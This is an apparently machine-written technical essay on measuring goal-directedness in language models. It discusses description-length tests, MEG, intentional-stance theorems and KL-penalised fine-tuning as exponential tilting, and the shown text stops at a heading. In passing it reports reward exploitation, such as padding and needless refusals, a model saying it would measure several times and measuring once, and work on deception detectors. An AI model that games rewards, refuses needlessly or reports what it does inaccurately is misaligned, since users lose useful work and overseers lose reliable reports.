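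A model with a shallow utility can still write harmful text. A sufficiently good predictor could continue the minutes of a meeting of ten engineers many times faster than a real meeting would run, and somebody could carry out the plans in the minutes. The reward for each token would still be only its log-probability, but the plans could be as goal-directed as any that people write.

The same account holds that prediction and reinforcement learning are not fundamentally different. The argument relies on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make a distant goal easier to learn. A simulated robot rewarded for reaching the 100-metre mark learns faster if it is also rewarded for moving forwards. Its designers can go on to reward particular strides, then particular joint angles, until every movement has a score. In the limit, the reward specifies the behaviour completely,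 and training the robot amounts to imitation.

For a language model, we can make this exact. Let the corpus continue a prefix s with the token y. A basic reinforcement learning method samples a token a from the model and changes the parameters in proportion to the reward times the gradient of log π(a | s). Set the reward to 1/π(y | s) if a = y and to 0 otherwise, and treat it as a constant when taking gradients. The average change is then

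$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(y\mid s)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(y\mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid s)=\nabla\log\pi(y\mid s)$$

which is exactly the direction of the pretraining update. On the toy prompt, if the corpus continues with "Paris" and the model gives it probability 0.4, the model samples "Paris" 40 per cent of the time and earns 2.5 when it does.

So a reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out pretraining, but the reward it needs depends on the model's current probabilities and therefore changes throughout training, and the prefixes come from the corpus instead of the model's own output. A fixed reward of 1 for matching the corpus would produce a different model. On the toy prompt, a model that samples its first token in the corpus's proportions matches the corpus 52 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and one that always begins with "What" matches it 60 per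 cent of the time, so the fixed reward favours the second model, which never answers the question. "No difference in kind" is a fair description of the update rule, provided that we allow rewards that no one would ordinarily call a goal.

Some people object to the vocabulary because of that proviso. They argue that in reinforcement learning and decision theory, rewards and utilities attach to outcomes or states of the world, so applying the words to a score for each token of a prediction invites confusion. Defenders of the usage answer that an agent is part of the world, so its own behaviour can be among the things it values. They are right as a matter of definition, since Shah's U is a utility over actions and is mathematically valid. But people who hear that a model has a reward tend to assume that it will take extra steps to get it, and no extra steps are needed when each token earns its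 reward simply by appearing.

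## Simplicity of the ascribed reward as the test of a real goal

Every system maximizes some reward, but describing most of these rewards takes as much space as a full record of what the system does. One natural test of a real goal is therefore whether the reward has a short description. We learn something about a system when a reward that fits in a sentence predicts thousands of its choices.

We can measure a description's length in bits, where recording an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts and either answers each one directly or replies with a question. An observer who thinks both equally likely needs 1,000 bits to record what the model did. Now suppose the observer guesses that the reward is "one point for answering directly", and this correctly predicts 990 of the responses. Writing down the guess might take 100 bits. Recording where it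 fails takes about 81 more, an average of 0.081 bits per response. The total is 181 bits, so the reward saves 819.

The shortest program for the reward log p is almost the same length as the shortest program for the base model's distribution p, because adding one instruction converts a program for either into a program for the other. Meta's Llama-2-7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters, which take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. An observer who ascribes the reward log p to this model has to write down those bits, or their shortest equivalent, before predicting the first word.

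### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance we work from its parts and the laws of physics, and in the intentional stance we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between them into a calculation and introduces it with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near its target" are about equally long. A mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

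In the formal version, a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a procedure for pursuing it. An observer sees inputs x and outputs y, and averages over all the devices d and all the goals u under consideration:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here π_u is a policy that pursues u but makes mistakes at some unknown rate, and each set of weights w adds up to one. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

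$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

In the most general version, a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its prior probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a Bayesian predictor will tend to avoid theories with hidden agendas, because ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times smaller.

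Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation in a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves through the grid, and the observer must decide whether it is an agent heading for a balloon or a device that reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 combinations of cell and last move, and four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices but only four goals. The table shows −ln of the probability that each mixture gives to the path, so lower is better.

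| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. Even the wasteful path to the blue balloon counts as agency, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the random path, the probability of a device is 0.92, but a device isn't a good explanation, because assuming four equally likely moves gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than that of either mixture.

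The outcome can also depend on which kinds of agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agents that may switch goals fit this path best, with a score of 30.3 (lower is better), compared with 64.5 for devices and 92.1 for agents with a fixed goal.

Computation also matters. Finding the shortest route to a balloon takes planning, and the agent mixture includes a planner without any penalty. Orseau and colleagues considered a speed prior, which penalizes devices for running time as well as length. This would penalize devices for planning but not agents, and if every device can also be written as an agent, everything may look like an agent. Their suggested remedy is to penalize agents more, for example by giving a utility of length ℓ the weight 2^−2ℓ.

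Orseau and colleagues don't apply their test to a language model, but the result for the log-probability reward follows from their definitions if agents also receive an entropy bonus. Suppose no description shorter than the base model fits its text. The device description then takes ℓ bits, and the agent description with the reward log p takes ℓ bits plus a few instructions. Both give every text the same probability, so the odds stay close to even however much text the observer reads, as they do for the thermostat. Under the doubled penalty for agents, the device description is favored by ℓ bits.

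### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that a system pursues a utility U. For a single decision s with a set of actions A, it is

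$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{U(s,a)/\beta}$$

For each possible level of expected utility, one of the policies π_β is the most random policy that reaches it. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues uses whichever inverse temperature β fits the agent best, so even an incompetent agent can count as pursuing a goal.

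In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting π_β also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability gives ln ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score, and a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. The temperature may be negative, so a mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19.

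MEG doesn't change when the utility is rescaled, and it is zero for a policy that acts at random or a utility that the system cannot affect. When the observer doesn't know the utility, MEG is the highest score of any utility in a chosen class. In the mouse example, this class is small because only three kinds of utility matter: preferring the cheese, preferring to miss it, and not caring.

A policy can score higher when the observer considers a wider class of utility functions, but the higher score doesn't mean that the observer has found the goal the policy was built for. In a gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because the goal became easier to reach by chance. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the policies always went to the nearest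 goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares.

If the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text.

We can derive exactly what a base model would score in that case. Let X be a finite set of completions and let the utility be log p. As before, π_β is proportional to p^(1/β) and equals p at β = 1. No other distribution predicts samples from p better, so β = 1 gives the maximum:

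$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\log p}(p)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)]+\log|X|=\log|X|-H(p)$$

The toy base model scores 1.10 − 0.90, or 0.20, which is slightly above the mouse's score. A die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time scores 0.29. The shifted model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) scores only 0.01, although it does far better than the base model on the raters' reward. With this utility, MEG just measures how far a distribution is from an even spread.

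MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to avoid this problem. The observer can exclude the system's own actions from the utility, as MEG allows, or penalize complicated utilities. MEG has no such penalty, and a penalty alone may not be enough. Given enough text, even a 112-billion-bit reward improves on chance prediction by more than 112 billion bits. It fails only when compared with the device description, which makes the same predictions and is just as long.

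### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a reward's simplicity by its sparsity instead of its program length, where a sparse reward is close to zero almost everywhere. They compare three ways of producing a policy for a decision problem: choosing it at random, finding a near-optimal policy for a random reward, and finding a near-optimal policy for a random sparse reward. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these procedures, for example sparse against random.

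The link to description length is easy to see in their small test problems, which had ten states and four actions. Writing down a deterministic policy takes 2 bits per state, or 20 bits. Saying which of the 40 state–action pairs carries the only reward takes 5.3 bits. If just one policy is optimal for that reward, naming the reward is a much shorter way of naming the policy. (This is a derivation from their set-up, and Xu and Rivera don't count bits themselves.)

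In these problems, classifiers learned to tell optimal policies from random ones. The best clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Optimal policies tended to avoid such actions and to visit states with many ways out.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, computing the loss on every token, on ten random tokens or on one random token per text. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, and it correctly ranked models tuned on a different set of problems by how sparse their loss was. They report accuracy above 70 per cent for the dense loss and call the results preliminary.

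This falls far short of detecting a goal, though. All these models learned to imitate worked solutions, and the classifier detected how much of each text they had learned from. Reinforcement learning is sparse in a different sense, because the model receives one score for an entire text it writes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can read goals off a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a separate classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they argue that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognizable. This conclusion seems too strong, because they probed raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera probed activations, which can differ systematically even when the weights show no pattern.

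### What "not offensive" costs

A tuned model looks much simpler to an observer who already has the base model, because the observer only has to describe the change. Suppose tuning has removed every offensive reply and left the relative probabilities of the others alone. If the base model gives an offensive reply with probability f, each remaining reply becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − f). An observer who knows about the change needs log₂(1/(1 − f)) fewer bits to encode each reply than one who uses the base model alone.

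English carries roughly 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, so "avoid offensive replies" takes about 30 bits. If f is 1 per cent on everyday prompts, the phrase saves 0.0145 bits per reply, and the total saving matches its length after about 2,070 replies. If f is 20 per cent on provocative prompts, this takes 93 replies. These values of f are invented, but 30 bits is a very small addition to 112 billion whatever the value of f.

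The phrase "avoid offensive replies" is a short description of a reward only if the reader already knows what "offensive" means. A base model has learned a good deal about that from its corpus. An observer without that knowledge would need a definition, which might itself take a large classifier. The phrase describes what the developers intend, which is simpler than what raters teach a model in practice. Raters may also favour long replies, or replies that agree with them.

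There is some evidence on how far such a learned reward can be compressed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out a tuned model's reply from among several replies by its baseline model, and used the network's score as an estimate of the reward behind the tuning. The estimate's correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89. Policies they trained on the estimate won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original tuned models.

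They then split the score into a sum of features, only a few of which are active for any one reply. Some features identified replies that exploited flaws in the reward, for example by padding or refusing needlessly, with more than 90 per cent precision. So a short list of features can account for much of the score on a given reply. But the reward network and its dictionary of features are large, and Beigi and colleagues don't count the bits needed to describe them. They also studied kinds of exploitation that other researchers had already documented, which were likely to have a simple explanation.

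A short description of the change is still not evidence of agency, because "the base model with a reward for inoffensive replies" and "the base model without its offensive replies" describe the same probabilities at about the same length. The tuned model is also in the same position as the thermostat, except that the comparison involves 30 bits instead of 112 billion.

### Pointing to the corpus

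If the observer may take the base model as given, a defender of base models can ask to take the corpus as given too. The reward "continue text as this corpus does" then has a very short description. Unlike the log-probability reward, it also leads to predictions that can fail. An observer can test them by measuring the model's loss on new documents from the same sources, and a badly trained model will do poorly.

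Even if a proper goal must make sense without a pointer to trillions of words, "write what people on the web would write next" meets that requirement as well as "avoid offensive replies" does, and it is only a few words longer. Turning either phrase into probabilities takes a great deal of background knowledge.

A fair comparison applies the same rule to both models. If a description can refer to the corpus or the base model without counting its length, both rewards are short. If it can't, the base model's reward has to include the corpus, and the tuned model's has to include the base model as well as the change. The tuned model's reward is then slightly longer, although the test needs it to be shorter. Xu and Rivera's criterion does separate the models in some cases, because the imitation reward is dense and a single score for a whole reply is sparse. But sparsity is different from shortness,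 and the reward "continue text as this corpus does" is short without being sparse.

### The choice of language

The number of bits needed to describe a reward also depends on the observer's language. In a language with a one-symbol name for Llama-2-7B, the model's log-probability reward takes almost no bits to describe. The standard response is to cite the invariance theorem, under which the lengths of the shortest programs in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other. This constant hardly matters for descriptions of billions of bits, but it can determine whether 30 bits is a lot.

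For agents and devices, the constant limits how strongly the test can favour an agent. If the device mixture contains all programs, it contains a planner that can run on any goal. If that planner takes c bits, every agent is also a device whose program is c bits longer, so M_d is at least 2^−c times M_g. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. This limit may be very high in practice, since a general planner takes many bits, but it depends entirely on how short a planner is in the chosen language.

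A reward can be much shorter than the behaviour it predicts only if the observer leaves out the length of the planner. The planner and the reward together are a program for the behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour can't be much longer than the two combined.

### Goals and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People make mistakes, so anyone who infers their preferences from behaviour has to infer their mistakes too. Very different combinations of preferences and mistakes fit the behaviour equally well and are about equally simple, so simplicity is not enough to identify the right one.

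The mouse goes towards cheese 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps it likes cheese and picks the better direction 80 per cent of the time, dislikes cheese and picks the worse direction 80 per cent of the time, or has no preference and simply has a habit of going towards cheese that often. All three explanations fit the behaviour exactly, and their descriptions differ in length by a few bits at most. Reversing both the reward and the planner always gives the same behaviour and adds about one instruction to the description. A perfectly rational agent that values doing exactly what it does also always fits, and its description is only slightly longer than that of the behaviour.

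The tuned model could be described as wanting to avoid offence and succeeding, or as wanting to offend and always choosing badly. We reject the second description because of what we assume about agents, or because we know that the developers' algorithm raised the probability of well-rated replies, and not because of its length.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's drives in most situations, so we can infer from a dog's actions what it believes about unattended food. We have no comparable list for language models, and researchers dispute whether they have drives at all. It is also hard to check what a model says against what it does when it only produces text. The paper suggests that coding agents may be easier to study, because they take actions that could contradict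 what they say.

### Whether agents and non-agents can be told apart

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, generalise the problem by leaving open the system's beliefs as well as its goals. They describe a system only by its outputs, given its inputs. An interpretation pairs an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in with an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability, in that environment, that success happens at least once.

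Every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. A system is the only optimal policy for some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the observer can posit an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go theorem for detecting agents by their behaviour. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they say their work calls into question whether the approach Orseau and colleagues propose can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

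Under the theorem, a language model's behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal when it decodes greedily, because it is then deterministic, but not when the same network samples its tokens. McGregor and colleagues show that a policy that acts randomly can be uniquely optimal if the competing policies have limited abilities. For example, a forgetful driver must take the second of two identical turnings but can't remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns, she takes the wrong one, and if she never turns, she misses both. Turning with probability one half gives her a one-in-four chance of taking the right one, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

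Trivial interpretations can't be dismissed as incoherent over time either. If a policy without such limits is optimal under one set of beliefs, then after each new observation it is optimal under an updated set. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the agent also assumes it has not succeeded yet.

These theorems concern which interpretations are possible, whereas Orseau and colleagues ask which is more probable when description length is taken into account, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet rank interpretations as better or more natural, and that such a ranking is a crucial part of Dennett's idea. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality. Description length gives one ranking, but it depends on a choice of language and planner that the behaviour does not determine.

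Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework rather than an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be ascribed at any level of detail. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tuned model's replies may fit "not offensive", "not offensive to the raters" and "not offensive in English" equally well on all the prompts an observer has tried. New prompts can distinguish these three goals, but finer distinctions will always remain.

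### Measurements on current models

Most experiments on language models avoid the inference by putting the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities on a task. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

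where R is the return on the task and "capable" means what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. Suppose that random choices give a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 0.67. A weak model that does its best scores 1, so the measure separates effort from skill in a way that MEG does not.

The four main tasks involved arranging three to five blocks into towers. In two, the model had to estimate the blocks' heights from noisy measurements, and in the other two the prompt gave the heights. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring one block, with 30 runs per setting. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only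 once. None of the eight models was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. An encouraging system prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only somewhat.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking has little bearing on current systems. The finding that the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks is more useful, since a real tendency should carry over to new situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this idea by changing the environment, giving agents several goals at once and examining their internal representations alongside their actions.

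Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursue a goal stated in the prompt, and they note that goals acquired in fine-tuning, such as keeping replies short, could conflict with it. All eight were fine-tuned, so the scores don't show how much of the models' tendency to pursue the stated goal comes from fine-tuning and how much a base model would already have.

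## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a tilt of the base model

When developers tune a base model with a KL penalty, the best possible result has an exact formula, which separates what the reward adds from what the base model supplies. The objective is the expected reward minus β KL(π, π0). The KL divergence is itself an average over the tuned model's completions, so we can put both terms under one sum:

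$$J(\pi)=\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\pi(x)}$$

The numerator gives each completion a positive weight, its base probability times an exponential of its reward. These weights don't add up to one, so we divide them by their sum Z:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Replacing the numerator with Zπ* gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

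Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β log Z. Hwang, Suri and colleagues write out the same proof line by line in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). π* is usually called the exponential tilt of π0.

On the toy prompt at β = 1, the rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 multiply the base probabilities by 1, 2 and 4, giving weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives tuned probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The optimal score is ln 1.6, or 0.470. The shifted model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) scored 0.416, which is lower by 0.054, its KL divergence from the tilted model.

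| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.310 | 0.111 | 0.369 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 0.897 | 0.570 |
| 0.1 | 0.000006 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.384 | 2.279 |

As β falls to zero, all the probability moves to C. B first gains probability and then loses it, because a completion is more likely than under the base model only if its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold is 0.470 at β = 1, which is below B's reward of 0.693, and 1.156 at β = 0.1, which is above it.

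Each tilt also has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base model. A policy with the same KL and a higher expected reward would have a higher J, which is impossible because the tilt maximizes J.

A completion the base model never produces has weight zero, so its probability stays zero after fine-tuning, whatever finite reward it gets. Every completion the base model can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a generator trained with a KL penalty can't collapse onto a few outputs. That is true only in the strict sense that no other output's probability reaches exactly zero. At β = 0.1, A's probability is about six in a million.

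### The tuned model's own log-probability

Like any distribution, the tuned model is optimal for its own log-probability reward, and the tilt formula relates that reward to the training reward r. The KL penalty is equivalent to a log-probability reward plus an entropy bonus, so maximizing r with the penalty is the same as maximizing r + β log π0 with an entropy bonus. Taking the logarithm of the tilt formula shows that this combined reward equals β log π* + β log Z, which is the tuned model's log-probability reward plus a constant.

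| Completion | r | log π0 | r + log π0 | log π* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.511 | −0.511 | −0.981 |
| B | 0.693 | −1.204 | −0.511 | −0.981 |
| C | 1.386 | −2.303 | −0.916 | −1.386 |

The last two columns differ by 0.470 in every row. Someone who sees only the tuned probabilities can therefore explain them as coming from either a base model with a preference for answers or a model with a preference for its own text.

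### Prior, evidence and posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the tilt as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the tilted model is the posterior. The derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O and assumes that a completion x gets a "yes" with probability e^(r(x)), so rewards must be zero or less. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, e^r is the probability that it is inoffensive.

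The toy rewards meet this requirement once we subtract ln 4 from each, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A judge now accepts A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C always. If we sample completions from the base model, the probabilities of drawing and accepting A, B and C are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1. By Bayes' rule, we divide these by their total of 0.4 to get the probabilities among accepted completions, which are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has the same probabilities.

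A real model has too many possible texts to enumerate, so training instead adjusts a network until its distribution is close to the posterior, a technique statisticians call variational inference. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log probability that the judge says yes, which here is log 0.4 = −0.916. The bound is −1.040 for the base model and −0.970 for the shifted model, and for the tilt it equals the log probability, −0.916. Hwang and colleagues note that the proof of the tilt formula also justifies variational inference in general.

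Korbak and colleagues value this reading because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to curse can define the target as the base model with every cursing reply removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled, then decide whether to reach it by training or by filtering samples. A bad result could come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation, and these need different remedies. Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, a claim that depends on how seriously one takes the target distribution as the goal of training.

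They acknowledge that their account didn't explain one regularity. In RLHF runs that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilt formula partly explains this. Let v be the variance of the reward under the base model. When β is large, tilting raises the expected reward by about v/β and produces a KL divergence of about v/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2v·KL). On the toy prompt, v is 0.216. At β = 10, √(2v·KL) and the actual gain are both 0.022, and at β = 0.5 they are 0.50 and 0.55. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the relation is exact at any β. A real training run may not pass through exact tilts, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

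### From control theory to chatbots

The formula predates its use on language models. From about 2006, control theorists including Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen and Konrad Rawlik studied KL control, in which a controller receives rewards but is penalised for departing from some default behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a pretrained network as the default. They trained a network to predict the next note in melodies, then tuned it by reinforcement learning with rules of music theory as the reward. Listeners rated the tuned network's melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original's. The researchers also applied the method to text descriptions of drug-like molecules, and the tuned model produced a higher percentage of valid molecules than the original.

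Jaques and colleagues also tried adding the original network's log-probability to the reward without an entropy bonus. The optimal policy for that reward is deterministic, so they had to add randomness when generating melodies. With the full KL penalty, the optimal policy is already stochastic and has the form of the tilt.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalized objective to language models and human preferences in 2019. Korbak and colleagues trace the standard RLHF method to that work.

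### Looking ahead, token by token

Generating text takes one decision per token, so the tilt over whole completions has to become a rule for the next token. When the reward arrives only at the end, the soft value of a prefix s is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

where the average runs over the base model's ways of finishing the text. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all completions that begin with s and then a, and dividing by the total for s, gives the next-token rule:

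$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(sa)-V(s))/\beta}$$

With no reward, V is zero everywhere and the rule gives back the base model.

Suppose a text begins with token a or token b, and the base model chooses each half the time. A good ending follows a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.3. A good ending has reward ln 4, any other ending has reward 0, and β is 1. The average of e^r is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3 after a and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 = 1.9 after b, so the soft values are 0.262 and 0.642. The tuned model chooses b with probability 1.9/(1.3 + 1.9), or 0.59, although b itself has no reward.

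The probability of a good ending also rises, from 0.3 to 0.63 after b and from 0.1 to 0.31 after a. Overall, it rises from 0.2 under the base model to 0.5 under the tuned model. If training had tilted each token's probability only by that token's own reward, the first choice would have stayed at 50–50.

The soft value differs from the ordinary average of future reward, which is 0.139 after a and 0.416 after b. Using these averages in the rule would give b a probability of 0.57. Hwang and colleagues make roughly this substitution on purpose. They steer models whose weights they can't change because they can reach them only through a paid interface. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, have a small trained network estimate the future reward of each, and replace unpromising attempts with copies of better ones. In principle, the surviving attempts are approximate samples from the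 tilted distribution. On three benchmarks of shopping, science and crafting tasks, this beat prompting alone, and with enough attempts it also beat reinforcement learning on a model whose weights they could change. They trained the network on ordinary sums of future reward, which they found worked well compared with the exact target, which takes more computation. Their tasks also involve outside events, and tilting a whole history would change the odds of lucky events, which no policy can control.

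The tuned model looks ahead relative to a reward given at the end, but we can also describe it as myopic by choosing different rewards. If the reward for each token is V(sa) − V(s), which is 0.172 for b and −0.208 for a, then a model that considers only the next token, with the base model as reference, picks b with probability 0.59. Looking ahead therefore does not distinguish tuned models from base models, since the base model is also myopic only relative to one choice of token rewards.

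### Where training departs from the formula

The tilt is the optimum over all distributions, but training searches only those that the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues point out that the tilt may lie outside that set. The identity for J still applies, so the best available network is the one with the smallest reverse KL (the mode-seeking direction) from the tilt.

Developers also rarely train until the policy stops changing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL reaches a threshold. It also cites a finding that, at the same KL, the penalty raised the reward model's score without improving true quality. One reason the penalty adds little is that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, already limits how far each update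 moves the policy.

A simplified calculation shows why stopping early can resemble a penalty. Suppose each update solves the penalized problem exactly, but with the KL measured from the current policy rather than the base model, and with weight τ. Each update then multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/τ) and renormalizes, so after k updates the policy is proportional to π0 e^(kr/τ). This is the tilt of the base model at β = τ/k, even though only the first update measures the KL from the base model. With τ = 10, stopping after 10 updates gives the β = 1 row of the table, and stopping after 20 gives the β = 0.5 row. Real updates match this calculation only roughly, because they use small samples and change a network's behaviour on many prompts at once.

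Some developers set β indirectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training to keep the KL near a target. The optimum is still a tilt of the base model, but its temperature, β, is known only after training.

#### Estimating the penalty

The exact KL is a sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Vedant Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates for each token. K1 is log(π/π0). K3 is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π), which has the same average and usually varies less.

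A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the estimate affects how strongly training reinforces each sampled text. It can also put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it directly, which ignores that changing the model also changes which texts it samples. Shah and colleagues derived the average update in all four cases and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

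| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Correct on average; stable | Zero on average; unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Wrong on average; partial or complete collapse | Wrong on average; stable |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss adds noise to the updates but doesn't change them on average. Probabilities add up to one, so increases for some tokens exactly offset decreases for others.

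GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek popularized for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss. For each token, this penalizes the forward KL, from the reference model to the model in training, instead of the reverse KL, which leads to a different optimum. If we treat the toy completion as a single choice, the best policy is βπ0(x)/(λ − r(x)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 1 it is about (0.36, 0.30, 0.34), which gives C more probability than the tilt (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) does. Applying the tilt formula to a model trained this way would therefore give the wrong reward.

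At β = 0.05, training with K1 in the reward also gave higher accuracy than training with K3 in the loss. The average gain for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions, while for Llama it was 16 and 4 per cent.

#### Weak penalties

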